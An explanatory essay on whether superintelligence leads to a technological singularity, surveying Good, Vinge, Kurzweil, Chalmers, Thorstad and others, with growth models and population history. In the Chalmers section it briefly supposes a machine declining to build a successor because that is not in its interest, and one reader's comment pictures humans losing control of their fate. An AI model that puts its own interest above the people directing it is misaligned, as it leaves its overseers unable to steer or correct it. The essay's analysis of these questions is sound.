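# Does Superintelligence Cause a Technological Singularity? Machine Intelligence and the Pace of Technological Change

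## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" mean?

Superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. A technological singularity is a period in which technology across many fields advances at an accelerating rate, far beyond any historical pace. Each of these could happen without the next. A superintelligent machine might improve its successors only slowly, and AI might improve rapidly while medicine and manufacturing continued much as before. People often conflate the three because a popular story links them, in which engineers build a machine smarter than themselves, the machine designs a smarter one, and a rapid stream of inventions of every kind follows.

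People use the word "singularity" on its own for all of these meanings and others. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the word as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Fortune (2026) reported the remark alongside Altman's memory of superintelligent AI as a distant dream, which suggests a smart machine more than a runaway one. In Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, said that to him the word means "the era that we're in". By December Altman was placing humanity at an earlier point, "the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, took that to mean AI advancing beyond human control and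 comprehension, and noted that the event has no agreed measurable threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, so far as he knew, none of the executives announcing the singularity had defined it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions himself and answered "not yet" to each.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his late friend and colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down; for instance, 1/x grows without limit as x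 shrinks towards zero. Ulam was paraphrasing, so we can't tell which words were von Neumann's. The recalled remark makes a claim about the rate of change and a vaguer one about life afterwards, but none about the level of machine intelligence.

Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), though he did not use the word "singularity". His definition set a very high level of ability: the machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He did not say how fast the explosion would be or estimate how long one machine would need to design the next. About technology in general, he wrote only that the first ultraintelligent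 machine would be the last invention people need make. He also declined to predict how later machines would work, because their designers would be ultraintelligent: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The modern term for Good's machine, "superintelligence", owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 1997 definition that Danaylov (2012) reprints in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He left open whether it would run on one computer, a network or cultured tissue, and whether it would be conscious. His definition does not specify any pace of change.

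Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined Good's machine with von Neumann's word. In a 1983 *Omni* article, in a passage that Danaylov also quotes, he predicted that the creation of minds greater than our own would bring a change as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which nobody outside can see into. This mattered to Vinge professionally because novelists who tried to imagine an interstellar future realistically kept running into this obstacle.

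Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, made claims about the level of intelligence, the rate of progress and the predictability of the future. He expected technology to create superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Progress would then be "much more rapid", and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". People would have to discard their old models of the world. Superhuman intelligence mattered most to Vinge. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, fast technology would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

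He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" would be a mind like ours running much faster, and "strong superhumanity" would be a mind better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might think for a thousand years without one human insight. Both terms describe a level of intelligence. A machine's thinking speed is separate from the pace of technological change, though it may well affect that pace.

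The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) responded to Altman's July remark by saying that "singularity" "has a precise meaning", the one Vinge gave it. That is hard to reconcile with Vinge's essay, which uses the word for a cause, its effect on progress and the resulting inability to predict what comes next.

### Kurzweil's change of emphasis

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a much wider public and shifted its meaning to the pace of technological change. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, described it as "a future period" in which the pace of technological change transforms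 human life irreversibly. He expected machines far beyond human ability, but presented them as one stage of an acceleration that he traced back through the whole history of technology and of life.

Kurzweil also disagreed with Vinge about how much people can foresee. In the 1980s he had found it difficult to look beyond the arrival of superhuman machines, but after twenty years of thinking about it he decided that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after they arrive. He wrote that growth would look vertical to people living through it, but that mathematically the rates "will still be finite".

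Kurzweil's description of a "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns explosive before a nearly vertical phase, is misleading because an exponential curve has no knee. It doubles in the same time at every point, and the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. For growth to speed up in the way he described, it would have to be faster than exponential. Kurzweil claimed this too, arguing that the growth rate in information technology was itself growing exponentially.

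### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 people had come to use "singularity" in such different ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the usages into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that each technological advance helps produce the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

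The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, holds that because human brains have produced all progress so far, minds better than human ones would create a different kind of future. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that once technology can improve on human intelligence, the improved minds can improve the technology, creating a feedback loop. The strong version claims that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a nuclear chain reaction causes more than one other to split. Ability would then surge until it reached physical limits.

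Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to the year 2099. The forecast contradicts the Event Horizon school's claim that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also assumes that superhuman engineers would not change the rate of doubling, while proponents of the Intelligence Explosion school expect them to increase it sharply.

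Absolute unpredictability looks like the least defensible of the strong claims. Yudkowsky illustrated it with chess, correctly noting that a person would have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a weak player who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence who will win.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity". Besides the themes of Yudkowsky's three schools, they are technology that improves itself, the mere emergence of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflexion point at which growth starts to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Some of these are close to opposites. At an inflexion point change stops accelerating, which is roughly when Kurzweil's singularity would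 end. D. J. LePoire, one of the researchers in Sandberg's survey, fitted a curve with such a point to the history of physics and found its midpoint, the singularity in this sense, in 1925.

Sandberg remarked that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He thought the word "singularity" had done harm because readers assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

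Sandberg also described a "linear takeover", which shows the difference between the level of machine intelligence and its rate of improvement. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If human ability is 100 and machine ability starts at 10 and rises by 5 points a year, the machine draws level after 18 years and reaches 160 after 30, without any acceleration. Sandberg added that people might still perceive an acceleration, because they notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it. A machine that seemed stupid for years would then appear to leap past them. A machine at 160 might speed up its own improvement, and Good plainly thought it would.

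### Altman's gentle version

The best-known recent use of "singularity" mixes these vocabularies. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon is the kind of image Vinge used, and "takeoff" is the usual name for the start of an intelligence explosion. The rest of the essay mostly follows Kurzweil. Altman wrote that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating", that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and that progress is "one smooth curve". He cannot have meant that prediction fails, because he made forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and expected living through the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable". He also did not claim that superintelligence had arrived, since he wrote that humanity was only "close to building digital superintelligence".

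Altman, then, uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change driven by AI. He gave most weight to using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which contribute more in turn. Marcus called the essay self-contradictory, and he has a case on one point. The essay uses the image of an event horizon, which is a boundary that a traveller crosses, but its last pages describe an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The curve looks like that from every point along it, so there is no boundary to cross.

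### Four claims

Four separate claims remain once the shared word is out of the way. Each asks for more than the one above it.

| Claim | Subject | Term | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists | Level of ability | Superintelligence | A system far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, however slowly anything changes afterwards |
| AI progress accelerates | Rate of change in one field | Intelligence explosion | AI's own contribution makes AI advance dramatically faster |
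| Technology in general accelerates | Rate of change in many fields | Technological singularity | Medicine, energy, materials and much else advance faster and faster, far beyond any historical pace |
| Some quantity becomes infinite | Behaviour of a model | Mathematical singularity | A quantity in the model reaches infinity at a finite date |

A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, concerns accelerating technology and does not require superintelligence. In Sandberg's linear takeover, superintelligence arrives without AI progress ever speeding up. Writers also use "singularity" for different claims. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, used it for the intelligence explosion, while the Singularity Institute, in a definition that Sandberg quotes, meant only the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.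 Unpredictability has no row in the table because it describes observers, who might find the future unpredictable under any of the four claims or, if Kurzweil is right, under none of them.

### Growth, acceleration and a simple speed-up

The two middle claims depend on what "accelerates" means. A rate of growth can be an amount per year or a percentage per year. A quantity that goes from 100 to 110 to 120 over two years grows by a constant amount, but its percentage rate falls from 10% to about 9%.

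Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. Something that doubles every two years goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in six years, growing by about 41% a year throughout. The amount added rises every year. By that measure the growth accelerates, which is how Kurzweil describes it, but in percentage terms it is steady. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, so continued improvement at the same percentage rate would not be a technological singularity, which requires a pace far beyond the historical one.

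In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time. Suppose the first doubling takes four years, the second two years, the third one year, the fourth six months, and so on, each half as long as the last. After four doublings, seven and a half years have passed and the quantity has grown sixteenfold. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the next six months, so the model has a mathematical singularity at year eight.

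Doubling times can also shrink more slowly. If successive doublings take 4 years, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, growth still gets faster without end, and the quantity reaches sixteen times its starting size after eight years and four months. But the doubling times add up to more than any fixed number of years, so the quantity is finite on every date. Kurzweil's "double exponential" growth is of this kind, so he could expect a technological singularity while denying a mathematical one.

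The last distinction is between a one-off speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration. In a one-off speed-up, the rate of progress rises to a new steady level. For example, a laboratory that makes 10 discoveries a year acquires a new instrument, and its output jumps to 30 a year and stays there. In self-sustaining acceleration, past progress keeps raising the rate while outside inputs stay fixed. Suppose a second laboratory also starts at 10 discoveries a year, but each year's discoveries improve its tools enough to raise the next year's output by 20%, with no extra staff or money. It makes 10 discoveries in the first year, 12 in the second, about 14 in the third and about 52 in the tenth.

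After ten years the laboratory with the instrument is still ahead, with 300 discoveries in total against roughly 260. It loses the lead in the twelfth year, and after twenty years it has 600 against nearly 1,900. An early count would therefore have favoured the laboratory that later fell behind, so the size of a speed-up is poor evidence of which kind it is. The better test is whether yearly output keeps rising while staff, money and computing hardware stay constant. If the second laboratory had kept doubling its budget, the extra money alone might have explained its rising output.

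## Does exceeding human intelligence imply accelerating technological change?

Good had no doubt that one would lead to the other, at least within AI. Once an ultraintelligent machine existed, he wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument takes two sentences and leaves some steps for the reader to fill in. Written out, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
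2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every machine after that.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

The reasoning holds up well as far as step 6, provided that "better" can mean better by any amount, however small. But the explosion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on, with the gain halving each time. The sequence never ends, and each machine is better than the one that built it, but none is ever 22% better than the human designers.

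Steady gains in each generation don't guarantee an intelligence explosion. At 10% a generation, machines need 49 generations to become a hundred times as able as people. That takes about four years if a generation lasts a month, and 98 years if it lasts two years. If the work also gets harder, so that each generation takes 10% longer than the one before, progress doesn't accelerate. A machine that starts at 100 reaches 110 after one year and 121 after another 1.1 years, and ability keeps growing by ten points a year. This is Sandberg's linear takeover, even though every machine is 10% better than its maker.

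Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also object to Good's "unquestionably". They write that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the feedback loop. They also point out that people often assume that fully automating AI research guarantees self-sustaining acceleration. A laboratory with no human researchers could still make slower progress every year.

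Good's argument has two more gaps. A machine that can design a successor may never do so. And an explosion in machine intelligence is rapid progress only in AI, so it would take a separate argument to show that medicine or energy would also advance faster.

### A stricter version of the argument

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He then needed three premises:

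- There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. He concludes that superintelligence will exist, which is a claim about the level of intelligence rather than the pace of technological change. His conclusion would still be true if the step from AI+ to AI++ took thirty years.

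The extension premise requires that people build the first human-level machine by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that easily yields more intelligent systems when improved. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent people. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron has the same weakness, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise now looks fairly safe.

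Amplification is harder to defend. It relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis rules out the shrinking sequence of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which is close to his own example of how it might fail. It needs to hold only until the gains add up to superintelligence, which might take a hundred generations. But the thesis covers only the size of each gain, so each generation could still take longer to develop than the last. To argue that progress would also be fast, Chalmers separately assumed that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains.

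Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AI takes over designing them. Each doubling makes the designers think twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. The model reaches a mathematical singularity after four years without the designers becoming more intelligent, though physical limits would stop any real process earlier. Chalmers considered the two explosions logically independent but thought they would work well together.

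Whether intelligence accelerates can also depend on the scale used to measure it. A score that goes from 100 to 200 to 400 rises by more each time, but its logarithm rises by the same amount. Chalmers admitted that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asked only for a measure that fits ordinary intuitions about intelligence. Such a measure may be enough to argue that machines will far surpass people, but it is a weak basis for saying how fast they will do it.

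Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent the feedback. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. He found the first two unlikely and took diminishing returns most seriously. Correlation obstacles would confine the explosion to abilities that few people care about. Manifestation obstacles, which he called defeaters, would stop people or machines from using the ability they have. Wars, accidents, shortages of resources or laws against building such machines could do this. A machine might also decline to build a successor because it judged that doing so was not in its interest. Chalmers thought such failures of motivation were the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

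Shortages of energy, chips or money could limit the pace of technological progress. Such shortages count as defeaters, so an argument that holds "absent defeaters" assumes they won't. Chalmers acknowledged that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of resources, but he expected energy to last for many generations of machines.

Chalmers showed that his argument for an intelligence explosion works without any notion of general intelligence if some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with it. A machine that keeps getting better at programming might not keep getting better at curing diseases. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make the explosion interesting, but he called the question open.

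### Doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputed the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will then accelerate for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude beyond humans. Even fast exponential growth is slow by this standard. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows more than a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

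Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and growth like this is an extraordinary claim.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process.
- Growth runs into limits on energy, capital and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

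He said that these put the burden of proof on defenders of an intelligence explosion, and that the defenders had not met it. He did not say that they make such an explosion impossible.

Thorstad's last reason is weaker than it looks. He noted that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cited research which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers's scale problem therefore affects sceptics' arguments as much as believers'.

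Thorstad was more convincing about the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had observed that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He added that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

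Thorstad made a similar point against Bostrom, who modeled the rate of improvement in AI as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement requires. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he supported this by supposing that AI capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, citing an estimate that it had to grow about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

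The best reply to Thorstad is that progress can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, provided the machines' research output grows faster than the difficulty. A reader made this point in a comment on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of his paper. Suppose the first doubling of machine ability takes four years, and each doubling also doubles the work that machines do in a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next two take three years and two and a quarter years. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take six years and nine years. Returns diminish in both cases, and whether progress accelerates depends on how steeply. The same reader also doubted that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, since some analyses find that economic growth has sped up over most of history.

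Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, answered recent critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argued that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also offered evidence and a mathematical model in support of the strong version. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI in ways that matter for safety. Both replies may be right about safety without supporting the case for a technological singularity, because AI could improve fast enough to become dangerous within a few months and then stop improving.

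### Superintelligence without acceleration

Progress could stop above the human level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, noted that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens when some limit takes hold, and that faster-than-exponential growth could end the same way. If the curve flattened at ten times human ability, the world would have superintelligence, but its abilities would no longer be improving. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the efficiency of AI can keep accelerating after its abilities hit a ceiling. Engineers would need less and less computing power to get the same superintelligence.

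Superintelligence might also bring a one-off speed-up. In discussing bottlenecks, Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster and one-tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, if a project needs nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for test results, a superintelligence that thought instantly would finish it in one year. A machine a thousand times cleverer would also need one year, unless it found a way to do without the test. In this case, the pace of research would rise tenfold and then stay constant.

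This also limits Vinge's reason for expecting much faster progress. He wrote that natural selection tests every change on real animals, while people can run through "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running those simulations much faster still would be as big a step again. The analogy works for problems that thought alone can solve, but a drug trial is more like natural selection, because doctors have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

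Acceleration could also be confined to AI development. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the broad abilities that most economically valuable work requires. If only the narrow abilities improved rapidly, AI laboratories would see extraordinary progress on their own problems, but people elsewhere would notice little.

Even a rapid rise to superintelligence would be poor evidence that AI was driving its own progress. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), fast growth in AI capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Companies can speed up growth by buying more computing power or hiring more researchers without strengthening that loop.

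### Acceleration without superintelligence

A company might have an AI system exactly as able as a good human researcher, and enough computers to run 100,000 copies of it. If the copies found a way to run the system on half the computing power, the company could run 200,000 copies on the same computers, and these would find the next improvement sooner. If each improvement takes less time than the last, research accelerates even though no copy is cleverer than the original. A fixed number of copies would speed up research only once, so the number of copies has to keep growing for the acceleration to continue.

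Many of the best-known models of an intelligence explosion work like this. As Ord explains, several of them define the amount of AI labour, *L*, as

*L* = *C* × *A*

where *C* is the computing power available for research and *A* is the efficiency with which AI uses it. If *A* doubles, so does the number of workers. The definition avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but Ord remarks that the result "isn't really a model of an *intelligence* explosion at all". He calls it an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since real AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and he says that nobody has yet properly modelled that part. If these models are right, technology could accelerate before superintelligence existed.

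They do assume that extra copies of an AI add to research as extra researchers would. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reader objected that two copies of one AI are not like two researchers, because each person brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of Ava, a hypothetical talented engineer at a leading laboratory, would start out identical but could retrain and develop their own ideas. A company that hired people instead would have to draw on a limited pool of talent, so its later recruits would tend to be worse than Ava. The reader accepted this for a few copies but said that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. The objection seems sound for exact copies and weaker if developers train their systems in different ways. In either case, the disagreement is about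 how much each extra worker contributes, and it does not depend on any worker exceeding human ability.

Some people would call a million human-level researchers working day and night a superintelligence, and perhaps they are one if judged by their combined output. But in that case the acceleration produces the superintelligence, which reverses Good's order of events.

### Does a literal singularity follow?

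In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten objected that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal, mathematical singularity in machine intelligence. He added that almost nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially, and that even such growth need not reach infinity.

He was right about infinity, as Kurzweil's double exponential shows, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to his historical claim in the comments. Christiano wrote that the human population's growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%, and that almost every measure of human output has sped up similarly over the long run. By his figures, growth has already accelerated without superintelligence. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but he thought the useful question was whether there is room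 for growth of 10% or 100% a year, since most people would call that a singularity.

Felten's objection therefore counts against a mathematical singularity but not against a technological one, which does not require the pace of change to become infinite. Even Ord, who writes about models that reach infinity, is not sure that anyone in the field believes the real quantity will do so.

### Does the future become unpredictable?

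Vinge expected both very fast progress and "an opaque wall across the future", but unpredictability doesn't depend on speed. Grandmasters can't foresee the moves of the best chess computers, even though chess is played no faster than it was before those computers existed.

A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* used the same idea against Thorstad. The reader argued that the break in history comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate, so the growth that follows hardly matters. Thorstad, who had insisted on sustained growth, replied that a short acceleration would resemble the population boom of the last two centuries, which was impressive but hardly a break. He was judging a break by how much changes, while the reader was judging it by who decides what changes and whether people can foresee it.

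Acceleration can also be predictable, as Kurzweil's school maintains. Faster change makes forecasts go out of date sooner, which is a more practical problem. If as much happens in one year as used to happen in five, a five-year plan has to cover 25 years' worth of change at the old pace.

Vinge's claim is stronger for a superior mind's methods than for its results. People could expect Deep Blue to win, for instance, because they knew its designers had built it to win. Chalmers made the related point that what happens in a world with superintelligent machines may depend largely on what they value. If their designers succeeded in making them value scientific progress, people could expect a great deal of it without understanding how the machines achieved it. If nobody knew the machines' goals, the future would be hard to predict even if technology changed slowly.

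## Was technological change accelerating before AI?

Christiano based his reply to Felten on the history of growth, which had already sped up many times over long before computers. Nobody measured technology for most of that time, so researchers use population as a stand-in. Until about two centuries ago, better tools and crops mostly fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before, so population growth is a rough sign of improving technology.

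Measured by world population growth, technological change accelerated greatly before AI. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) puts growth at less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, a rate at which the population doubles in about 95,000 years. Growth averaged 0.037% a year over the next ten thousand years (doubling in about 1,900 years) and 0.073% a year from then until 1600 (about 950 years). The ancient figures could be badly wrong without changing the ranking of the three periods. Researchers disagree about whether the acceleration was smooth, what caused it and whether it has stopped.

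### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. In most species, they noted, crowding makes animals compete, so growth slows as numbers rise. But people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster than a small one. Their formula was

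*N* = *K* / *τ*^*k*

where *N* is the number of people, *τ* is the number of years left until "doomsday", and *K* is a constant of about 179 billion. The data gave *k* a value of 0.99. Because that is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left halves, which gives a mathematical singularity at the end date. The best fit put the end late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was a joke: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

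The formula worked well for about three decades. The real population began to fall behind it around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). Shendruk (2026) noted in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula predicted the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For the start of 2025, it gives about 96 billion people, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

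The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, but not because of famine or lack of space. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The paper did discuss birth control, though. It estimated that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level to hold the population steady, and it described a hypothetical control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to do this. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, without any such mechanism. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, wrote in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never expected the doomsday, and that his larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

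### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve and a plausible story about cooperation, but no economics. Kremer supplied some. In his model, output depends on technology, people and land:

*Y* = *A* × *p*^*α*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the population, and the amount of land is fixed. The exponent *α* is less than 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.

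Suppose someone invents a better plough. Output rises, and for a while everyone has more to eat. More children survive, and the population grows until income per head is back where it started. Technology therefore determines how many people there are.

People also determine how fast technology improves. Kremer assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a population twice as large gets twice as many inventions and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

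growth rate of population = *g* / (1 − *α*) × *p*

With twice as many people, the percentage growth rate is twice as high, so the next doubling takes half as long. Growth is therefore super-exponential, and if nothing interrupts the feedback loop, it ends in a mathematical singularity.

Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. In his simplest regression, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The last column of the table below applies that figure to some of his population estimates.

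| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% | 0.28% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1920 | 1,813 | 0.92% | 0.95% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

A correlation like this can't establish cause, so Kremer compared regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have become more technologically advanced. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced and the most densely populated, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated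 that the four regions still inhabited had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order by chance alone.

That is suggestive, but it comes from only four or five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than their sizes. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if the feedback is about six times as strong as the regression estimate, and even then it predicts far too few people in the Americas.

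Kremer could also explain why the loop between population and technology broke. Population can only grow so fast, but the growth rate of technology keeps rising with the number of people, so technology eventually outpaces population and income per person rises for good. Extra income leads to more surviving children when parents are poor, but parents with high incomes have fewer, partly because their time is worth more and education costs more. Population growth then slows, and new inventions no longer add to the number of inventors as they used to.

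### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Kremer's loop implies that growth speeds up a little with every addition to the population. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Hanson found that a few long periods of steady growth also fit the record. He identified three modes in a two-million-year series for world output: hunting, farming and industry. According to Sandberg, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. A curve like von Foerster's fitted worse in Hanson's comparison.

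Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with output doubling in days. The evidence is weak because the pattern consists of two transitions. His modes also describe when growth changed without identifying what would start the next mode.

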